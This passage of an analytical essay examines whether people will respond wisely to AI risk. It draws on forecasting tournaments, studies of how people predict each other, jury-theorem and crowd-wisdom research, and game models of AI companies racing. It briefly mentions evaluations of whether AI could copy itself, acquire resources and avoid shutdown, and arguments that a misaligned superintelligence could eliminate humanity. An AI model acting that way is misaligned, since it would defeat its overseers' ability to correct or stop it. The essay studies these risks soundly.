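| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% / 22% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| Two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |

The concerned participants expected some government action. They thought a testing law far more likely than the sceptics did, but they didn't expect to learn anything about the risk from it. The sceptics were more confident on another question about AI regulation, at 50% to the concerned group's 36%. Even if the world agreed to a six-month pause, the concerned group's estimate of the risk would be about a hundred times the sceptics', though a short pause is much less than an adequate response.

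These figures don't isolate the effect of each event. If the world has agreed to a pause, AI may also have done something alarming. This may be why the concerned group's estimate was higher, at 25% against 21%, if the public became very worried about AI.

Their answers about deadly AI accidents were especially unstable. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk if such accidents happened was 37%. On a later version, which they were meant to consider for about an hour, it was 17%. The group was small and the wording may have changed, so the drop may mean little. But we would expect such a change from people unsure whether an accident would mostly reveal the danger or mostly improve the response.

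The researchers also found no event due by 2030 that would settle the argument. One of the best candidates was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The assumption that humanity responds wisely to danger may matter most in the more distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics may have expected AI far beyond human ability to take a very long time to arrive, or they may have trusted people to stay in control of it. The institute lists this as a question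 for further research.

A reader of the institute's online summary also noticed that the sceptics' summaries of the concerned participants' case left out the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics themselves argued that many things would have to go wrong for it to die out. They seem to have followed the technical arguments better than the argument about how much people would have to do.

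### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI risk in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often covers AI. Two language models separately summarised each guest's views and broke them into premises and conclusions, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for where each pair first diverged.

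In arguments about extinction, 37% of the pairs diverged over what causes what, 27% over a forecast that the guest didn't explain, and only about 1% over moral values. This fits the 2023 study, in which people who all wanted humanity to survive disagreed about whether it would.

Truong and colleagues conclude that both this debate and the one about AI and jobs are really about bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited information, foresight and ability to reason. In their account, optimists see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect it to develop in ways its designers cannot foresee. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argued on the podcast that society would keep improving its safeguards, as engineers did over decades with jet engines.

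This conclusion is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The models sorted the guests' disagreements into 63 questions, which the researchers grouped by hand into 12 themes and then interpreted. Nobody measured how rational each guest thought people were. A guest could also believe that AI is inherently unpredictable, however wise its makers are, which is a view about AI more than about people.

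The percentages are also less reliable than they look. The study compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, so a single argument could count many times. On jobs, for instance, 13 conclusions produced 42 pairs. Two doctoral students checked arguments drawn from 30 of the summaries. At least one of them had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments in the original version, though they fully accepted 196 of 200 when they repeated the exercise in June 2026. But the models had written those summaries, so this check could not show whether the models had misreported what a guest said.

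The later version lists arguments made by guests on one podcast, which is more direct evidence. Ten guests argued that technology was outpacing human wisdom and oversight, nine that AI was advancing faster than safety work and public understanding, and six that complacency or denial would delay safety measures. Four argued that human oversight and safeguards could manage the risk. Twelve made the more technical argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. Doubts about how well people will respond are a common part of the case for worry, at least among these guests.

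### How the forecasters' predictions turned out

The sceptics in the 2023 study had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

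By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. On average, the superforecasters had given this result and the actual results on three standard AI tests a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

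This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The four AI results mostly reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. On all 38 questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule of predicting no change, although combining many people's forecasts made them considerably more accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

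The superforecasters' mistake is still relevant to one of the four disagreements in the 2023 study, how fast AI will improve. Anyone whose low estimate of the risk depends on slow progress should raise that estimate. But people who expect society to keep control of even very capable AI could accept the correction without becoming much more worried.

The results include little about how people respond to danger, except perhaps on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also remained more expensive than either group had expected. Forecasters overestimated how quickly people would develop these remedies for a known danger, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias. But two technologies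 are too few to support a general rule, and both may have been harder to build than people thought.

### What the assumption changes in practice

A project that removes a tenth of the risk from AI lowers it by two percentage points if the risk starts at 20%, but by only 0.2 points if it starts at 2%. The assumption about how wisely humanity will respond can therefore affect how much effort AI deserves compared with other dangers, such as pandemics.

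The assumption about human judgement matters less for precautions with small downsides. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. That seems right for safety testing, which would be worthwhile at either probability, but less obviously right for stopping AI development for decades, which would mean giving up large benefits.

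The assumption also affects where extra effort is worth most. In the earlier example, where people respond well in the easy case and badly in the hard one, 98% of the risk comes from the hard case. Raising the chance of an adequate response by one percentage point reduces the total risk seven times as much in the hard case as in the easy one. Even someone who trusts people in general should therefore spend most of their effort on situations where people are likely to fail, unless almost nothing can be done about them. If many others will join in once the danger is obvious, people who start early should do the work that latecomers won't have time for, such as research that takes years.

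Campaigners must also decide whether to warn the public or work quietly through experts. Warnings are most useful if people would otherwise neglect the danger. If people are more likely to overreact, the case for leaving policy to well-informed specialists, as Barnett prefers, is stronger. Suppose a public campaign would raise the chance of an adequate response by ten percentage points if people were inclined to neglect the danger, but lower it by five if they were inclined to panic. The campaign would be worthwhile if the chance that they were inclined to neglect it was more than one in three.

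The effect of a warning may depend as much on who gives it as on who hears it. In the 2023 study, the most informative event before 2030 for each group was a change of mind among people it already trusted (superforecasters for the sceptics, AI safety researchers for the concerned group). If officials respond similarly, even a sound warning from a campaigner they distrust may achieve little.

Working through experts and warning the public can also help each other. Officials who privately accept expert advice may be unable to act on it without public support, and a worried public needs someone to work out what it should ask for.

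## Whether people misjudge how others will behave

Officials who hide a danger because they fear a panic are predicting how other people will behave, and so is anyone who estimates the chance of an adequate response to AI. Psychologists and economists have tested many such predictions by asking people what others will do and then checking what those others do. The errors are often large and go in both directions. People tend to be too pessimistic about whether strangers mean well, and are sometimes too optimistic about whether strangers will make an effort or stand up to authority.

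### Paying to limit climate change

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked how many out of 100 others in the same country would do so. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* reports that 69% said they would. On average, people guessed that 43% of others would, and the average guess was too low in every country.

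American research has found much the same. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber reported that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but the average American estimated that support at about 40%.

People with no idea of the answer may guess near the middle, which would make their guesses too low wherever most people are willing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the average guess was also too low in the 11 countries where no more than half were willing.

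A more serious problem is that the survey recorded what people said they would pay, not what they actually paid. The researchers did check their question on a sample of Americans, and those who said they would pay 1% gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. So the answers bear some relation to behaviour, but they don't show that 69% of the world would give up 1% of their income every month. If the true figure were 45%, people's estimates of others would have been about right, and their error would have been to overstate their own willingness to pay.

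Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found an error of that kind among Cornell University students in a study published in 2000. Before a charity flower sale, 83% of the students predicted that they would buy a flower, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43% did, so the students overestimated each other by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40. If Epley and Dunning had stopped before the sale, as the Gallup interviewers in effect had to, they might have concluded that the students underestimated each other by 27 percentage points.

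### Returning lost wallets

Other studies have measured what people do. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 17,303 wallets in 40 countries. Research assistants handed each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office or similar place, said they had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained money. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

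On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose again. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 economists to predict the American results. The table compares these predictions with the actual results. The American return rates in the first two rows come from Smithsonian Magazine's *People are surprisingly honest about returning lost wallets*.

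| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 57% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% (all three countries together) | 55% | 66% |

Alain Cohn told the University of Zurich that "we mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish." This fairly describes one error, since most of the public expected wallets with more money to be returned less often, and they were returned more often. But both groups also greatly overestimated how many empty wallets would be returned, and somewhat overestimated returns of wallets with a little money.

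These errors may have different causes. People seem to have overestimated how diligent the employees were and underestimated how much their consciences would affect them. An employee who ignored an empty wallet gained nothing, and probably just didn't bother to write an email. Money made it harder to do nothing because keeping the wallet would then feel like stealing, as people confirmed in a separate survey. Employees were also about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner.

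The experiment has held up fairly well, though employees who don't email a wallet's owner aren't always being dishonest. In China, employees emailed the owners of only 7% of the empty wallets and 22% of those with money. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment there, in a study published in 2023, they saw similar email rates but could recover many more of the wallets than staff had emailed about, because staff had kept them safe.

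The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing*, from 2025, used the same wallets to argue that people are far too pessimistic about each other. It compared the return rates for wallets with money to answers from a 2019 poll, which asked people how likely they would be to get a lost wallet back if a stranger found it. The actual rate was 1.83 times the expected one. But the people polled chose between "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" and "very likely", which the researchers counted as 0%, 50% and 100%. This gives an expected rate of 34% for Americans, about half of what Cohn and colleagues' American respondents predicted for a wallet with $13.45 in it. Whether Americans look too cynical or slightly too trusting therefore depends on the question they are asked. The wallets were also handed to employees at reception desks, who may be more reliable than the strangers the poll asked about.

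Some of the gaps are too big for the wording to explain easily. In an earlier experiment in Toronto, people returned more than 80% of dropped wallets, although the expected rate was 23%. People do have a reasonable idea of where strangers are honest, since more wallets tended to come back in countries where they expected more to. Their mistake is mostly about the overall level of honesty.

People also underestimate how readily others will help when asked directly. In a 2008 study by Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake, students had to get strangers to fill in five questionnaires. They expected to ask about twenty people, but needed to ask only about ten. This is better evidence of undue pessimism than the climate survey, because the strangers actually helped.

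### Whether people think others are getting worse

Someone might accept that earlier generations dealt with serious dangers and still doubt that people today could. Many people think their contemporaries are worse than people used to be. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions on the subject that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined. The results were similar for 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

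To test the belief that morality is declining, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people answered them between 1965 and 2020, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers. Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion. They think it arises because people hear mostly bad news about the present, while bad memories of the past become less upsetting over time.

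If so, people should see little or no decline in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of that time. Mastroianni and Gilbert found this pattern in a study of 387 people. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) reports the same pattern among 533 new participants.

The replication confirms what people believe about the past, but it didn't test whether they are wrong. The essay *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* argues that Mastroianni and Gilbert haven't shown that people are wrong either, partly because most of the repeated questions about specific behaviour cover only the years from about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few older series, the share of Americans who said they trust other people fell from about 45% to about 30% over some fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert's method counts this as a negligible change,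 because a steady fall of that size would explain only about 0.8% of the variation in individual answers. People disagree so much within any single year that even a large decline can explain little of the variation.

Falling trust doesn't prove that people have become less trustworthy, since it may be part of the same illusion. The few studies of behaviour have found mixed results. According to the World Happiness Report, Americans in 24 cities helped strangers slightly less often in 2005 than in 1994, but cooperation among Americans in experiments rose between 1956 and 2017.

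The essay also suggests that each generation judges the world by the standards it learned when young. People who grew up in the 1940s may see decline because fewer Americans now go to church or wait until marriage to have sex. This would also explain why people think things went wrong after they were born. But such a decline, even if real, is weak evidence about whether a society can regulate a dangerous technology. Anyone who dismisses past successes because they think people were better then needs evidence that the abilities behind those successes have declined.

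### Where people expect too much

People can also badly overestimate others. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. He described the experiment to fourteen psychology students at Yale, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would continue to the highest level. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 did. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in the 2000s, stopping much earlier for ethical reasons, and found only slightly less obedience. Some of Milgram's volunteers probably suspected that the shocks were fake, but the students' prediction was still far too low. The result is relevant to anyone who expects uneasy employees to refuse when their managers tell them to continue with a dangerous project.

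Psychologists have studied several kinds of overconfidence that are less directly relevant because they concern people's views of themselves. One is optimism bias, a tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence justifies. In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported that students thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as a heart attack or a divorce. Many later studies have found the same pattern, but Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that it can appear without any bias. If 5% of students will get a disease, the other 95% would be right to say that their risk was below average. Researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern is real bias.

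The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, is better supported by evidence. In a study that Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 1994, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. But people in the same series of studies did not underestimate how long others would take.

Large organisations also miss their targets. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found in 2002 that transport projects such as railways and bridges had cost an average of 28% more than estimated. They suspected that promoters had deliberately given low figures to win approval, so the overruns may be partly due to dishonesty rather than misjudgement. If a government or an AI company says that its safeguards will be ready in two years, outsiders have good reason to expect them later. Outsiders who already discount such promises don't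 need to become more pessimistic because of the planning fallacy.

A third finding is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described it in 2002, after asking students and airport travellers how prone they and others were to various errors of judgement. The effect has replicated well. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues reported three experiments with 969 participants, who again rated themselves as much less biased than other people.

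People with the blind spot may be right about how biased others are and wrong only about themselves, so it doesn't establish that people underrate each other. It does give both sides of the argument about AI a reason for modesty. A pessimist who thinks the public cannot reason about the danger, and an optimist who thinks worried people have been carried away by fear, may each be overlooking in themselves the errors they see in everyone else.

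### How a worried majority can stay silent

If people underestimate how many others share their concern, they may do nothing even when most of them want to act. Pluralistic ignorance, which Yudkowsky blamed for the students' silence in the smoky room, can affect a whole society in this way.

Suppose that eight of the ten managers at a company privately want to delay a risky product. Each would object if they expected at least five others to agree, but each guesses that only three would. So none of them objects, and each takes the silence as confirmation. An anonymous vote could delay the product without changing anyone's opinion of it. A vote would help much less with a collective action problem, in which ten rival companies might still race even though each knows the others are worried.

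A study in Saudi Arabia shows that correcting such a misunderstanding can change behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that 87% of a sample of married men in Riyadh thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers then told half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, the wives of the men who had been told the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

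It is less clear that this would work for climate change. In the Gallup survey, people whose guess about others was one percentage point higher were, on average, 0.46 points more likely to be willing to pay. If a higher guess caused greater willingness, correcting the average error of 26 points would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness may instead cause the higher guess, because people who are willing to pay may assume that others are too.

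Experiments on climate messages have been disappointing. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of eleven messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One told people that others were more concerned about climate change than they might think. Even the most effective message raised support for climate policies by less than 3%, and none persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. The Saudi men may have worried mainly about what their neighbours would think, and the true figure could ease that worry, but learning that others are willing to pay for climate action doesn't reduce its cost.

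### From wallets to AI

Polls show that many people worry about AI, but no published survey up to December 2026 seems to have also measured how worried the same people think others are. So nobody knows whether there is pluralistic ignorance about AI, or how large any error would be. A good survey would also measure what people would give up to reduce the risk, such as cheaper services or faster medical progress, and what they think others would give up. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the climate survey, because people can say they are worried without giving anything up.

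Until somebody does this, the argument that forecasters underestimate the response to AI has to rest on studies of quite different behaviour. Most of these studies tested ordinary people predicting what other individuals would do. Experts may do better, though perhaps not by much. In the wallet study, 29% of the economists correctly predicted that wallets containing more money would be returned more often, compared with 18% of the public.

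The tasks also differ from responding to AI. A receptionist with a stranger's wallet knows the right thing to do and can do it in two minutes. A government faced with a new AI system may not know whether it is dangerous, and several agencies and foreign rivals may have to agree before anything happens. Honesty and generosity would help, but foresight would also be needed. The empty wallets are perhaps a closer comparison, because an early warning about AI may also reach somebody who has nothing to gain by ignoring it but is busy with other things.

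These studies are therefore a reason to think better of people's motives, but hardly of their competence. How much they change an estimate of AI risk depends on which of the two the forecaster doubted. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe without an adequate response, and no chance with one. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the people in charge will be willing to do what is necessary, and a 40% chance that they will succeed if they are willing. The chance of an adequate response is then 20%, and the risk is 32%. If the forecaster reads about the wallets and raises the chance of willingness to 80%, the risk falls only to about 27%. For a forecaster who was sure that willing people would succeed, the same change would cut the risk from 20% to 8%.

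## Whether sensible individuals make a sensible group

A group may decide much better or much worse than its members would alone, so people who are willing and able to deal with a danger can still fail to do so. The research is more encouraging about how groups judge than about how they act. Individual errors of judgement can cancel out, but one reckless member can sometimes undo everyone else's restraint.

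### When a majority is wiser than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what people now call the jury theorem. It concerns a group that votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong answer. If the votes are independent and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse.

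| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Almost never |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Almost always |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, about 61 of them will be right on average. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which happens about 2% of the time.

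The assumption that voters judge independently is the weak point. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that their votes will still be correlated if they rely on the same evidence or were taught to think about it in the same way. Suppose all 101 voters read the same official report, which is misleading one time in five. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the report is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, and adding more voters wouldn't help, because the majority nearly always follows the report.

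The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea of an infallible crowd untenable but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to judge better. That claim holds even in this example, since 80% is better than 60%. For AI, the shared report might be the safety tests that a few companies publish. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, asking more people who have read the results is unlikely to reveal it.

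### Copying and discussing

People also influence each other directly. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times, and earned money for accurate guesses. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses, or neither.

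When students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. As the range of guesses narrowed, the true answer also ended up nearer its edge. An official who consulted such a group might therefore mistake its agreement for accuracy.

A simple identity helps to explain this result. If we measure errors by squaring them, then:

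error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity of their guesses

For example, if the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Their mean guess is 105, with a squared error of 25. The difference, 625, is the diversity of the guesses, defined as their average squared distance from the mean guess.

In the Zurich experiment, the students' answers became much less diverse while the group's error stayed about the same, so the average error of individual students must have fallen. They were right to pay attention to each other and had some reason to feel more confident. But consulting all twelve students now had less advantage over consulting just one.

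Other researchers have found that influence can also improve the group's estimate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed four of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was about twice as accurate as the average of 1,400 people's independent guesses. When people reconsidered the other four questions without discussing them, the crowd's error fell by less than 3%.

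Two differences from the Zurich experiment may explain this. People could give reasons as well as numbers, and participants in a smaller laboratory version said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments. The groups were also separate, so each could make its own mistakes. Discussion made opinions more alike within groups but less alike between them, which preserved the diversity that makes averaging useful. However, all the improvement came from four questions, and a height is much easier to reason about than the behaviour of a future AI.

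Whether influence among members makes a group more accurate also depends on the pattern of their first guesses. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that groups became more accurate when members had equal influence and less accurate when one person dominated. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that unequal influence can help when a few people guess far too high. Those guesses distort a simple average, but a person who happens to be influential is unlikely to have made one of them. So no single way of organising a group is best for every question.

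AI may itself become a source that everyone shares. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. At face value, this means averaging the three models is worth only about 1.2 independent forecasts. That probably overstates the problem, because some of the correlation comes from surprises nobody could have foreseen. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

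Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, repeated the discussion experiment with AI models. Discussion reduced errors when the models came from different families, but not when they were copies of one model. A government that asks several AI systems for advice about AI may therefore get fewer independent opinions than it expects if those systems run on the same model.

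### Whether voters' mistakes cancel out

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and varied groups will usually make better political decisions than a small elite, even a clever one. She relies partly on the jury theorem and partly on the benefits of discussion among people who think differently. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum doubts that the accused made the fatal wound because he knows how people hold a switchblade, which a jury of lawyers might not have known.

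In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' mistakes don't cancel out because so many voters make the same ones. He used a 1996 survey of about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists, in which the public was much more likely than the economists to blame the country's economic problems on foreign aid, immigration and technology that replaced workers. A large gap remained after Caplan adjusted for differences in income and politics between the two groups.

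Caplan thinks voters have little reason to give up false beliefs they enjoy. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter's own false belief about trade does them almost no harm. He doesn't think the voters are stupid, and the same person might reason much more carefully about buying a house.

Caplan's evidence depends on the economists being right. Landemore replies that experts may share blind spots, and economists' record on trade gives her some support. Research since 2013 has found that imports from China did lasting damage to many American towns, which few economists had expected. But voters who thought foreign aid was one of the largest items in the federal budget were still wrong, because it was about 1%.

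Landemore and Caplan could both accept the mathematics. They disagree about how often voters err in the same direction, and the answer probably varies from one issue to another. Caplan's method is hard to apply to AI because the experts disagree too widely to provide a standard. Most voters could overestimate the danger if they picture the killer robots of films, or underestimate it if they judge future systems by the harmless chatbot on their phones.

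### Two companies in a race

A group can act badly even if all its members judge correctly. In the table below, two AI companies each decide whether to race or slow down. The first number in each pair is how good the outcome is for company A, and the second is how good it is for company B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

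If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A should race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. This is a collective action problem in its simplest form, and an example of the bad equilibria that Yudkowsky described in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Better judgement won't change the outcome, because neither company has made a mistake.

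The companies may choose differently if racing also endangers them. Suppose that if either company races, each loses 2 points because of the risk of a catastrophe.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does, and to race if B races. Economists call this a coordination game. Each company will slow down if it trusts the other enough to do the same. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to. Companies in this position have good reason to propose slowing down together, as the heads of several AI companies did in 2026.

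Trust is much harder to sustain among many companies. If any one of ten companies can create the danger by racing, a company that slows down can prevent it only if the other nine slow down too. Even if each of the nine were 90% likely to slow down, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would is only 39%. Slowing down becomes the better choice only when each is at least about 93% likely to slow down.

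In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that incentives are part of the explanation but think people make too much of them. As an example of such incentives, they quote Elon Musk saying that AI was coming anyway, so he could be either a spectator or a participant. They put more weight on wishful thinking, on a professional culture that has grown used to enormous risks, and on people who repeat warnings without really believing them. They point out that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, while engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years.

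The two explanations suggest different remedies. Companies that race because of their incentives need an enforceable agreement, but better evidence might be enough for companies that race because they misjudge the danger. Both explanations can be true. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will act as if the first table described its situation, even if the second does, so bad judgement can turn a solvable coordination problem into a race.

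### When one actor is enough

Some actions need only one person to take them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can go ahead alone. If the project is harmful, it will still happen if even one member wrongly thinks that it's a good idea. With N members who each have an independent chance p of making that mistake:

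chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If they could go ahead only after a majority vote, the chance of the group wrongly doing so would be about 1 in 7,000. The difference comes from the decision rule, since each person's judgement is equally good in both cases.

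Bostrom and colleagues describe this as roughly the reverse of the jury theorem. As a group grows, its average opinion tends to become more accurate, but its most optimistic member tends to be further from the truth. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

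The assumption of independence matters here too. Shared sources of information make a majority less reliable, but they also leave fewer chances for one actor to be wrong alone. If all ten actors relied on the same report and always made the same mistake, the chance of somebody going ahead would be only 10%.

The same arithmetic applies when any member can block a good project. If a treaty to restrain AI needed ten countries to agree, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty would have a 65% chance of failing. AI may face both problems, because a single developer might be able to build a dangerous system and an effective ban might need nearly everyone's consent.

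Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should become more reluctant to act alone. They might talk to the others first, or ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided not to act. In one version of their model, a person should require about twice as much expected benefit before acting when four people could act as when two could.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that this advice would have discouraged many of history's benefactors, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better. The objection is persuasive for most new ideas, because society can usually drop a bad one, but it is much weaker for an action that might be impossible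 to undo. One reader of the essay suggested that people should think independently but act together, which would keep the diversity that good group judgement needs without letting the most optimistic person decide for everyone.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

Experimenters have also tested whether groups will pay to avoid a shared loss. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which students were given €40 each and put in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund for preventing climate change. Students kept the rest of their money if their group raised at least €120, an average of €20 each, and otherwise risked losing all of it.

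| Chance of losing the money if the group missed its target | Groups that reached the target | Average amount left for someone who paid nothing, if the group missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At a 10% risk, it was therefore sensible not to pay, and at 50%, paying made no difference on average. Missing the target was clearly a failure only for the groups facing a 90% risk, and half of those groups missed it. Most of them came close, which was the worst result, because they had paid nearly as much as success required and probably lost the rest of their money anyway.

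Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed might learn to do better if they played again. Groups might learn this way from dangers that recur, but not from an existential catastrophe, because nobody gets a second attempt after one.

Those students could see what others had paid but could not discuss what to do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players propose a target and pledge a contribution before paying. They divided 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost each member about €15.

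| What the players knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The group needed 150 chips, and failure would cost €15 each | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The group needed 150 chips, and failure would cost €10 to €20 each | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The group needed somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and failure would cost €15 each | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both the number of chips and the cost were uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

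When players knew how many chips they needed, nearly everyone kept their promises. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but bought about half as many chips.

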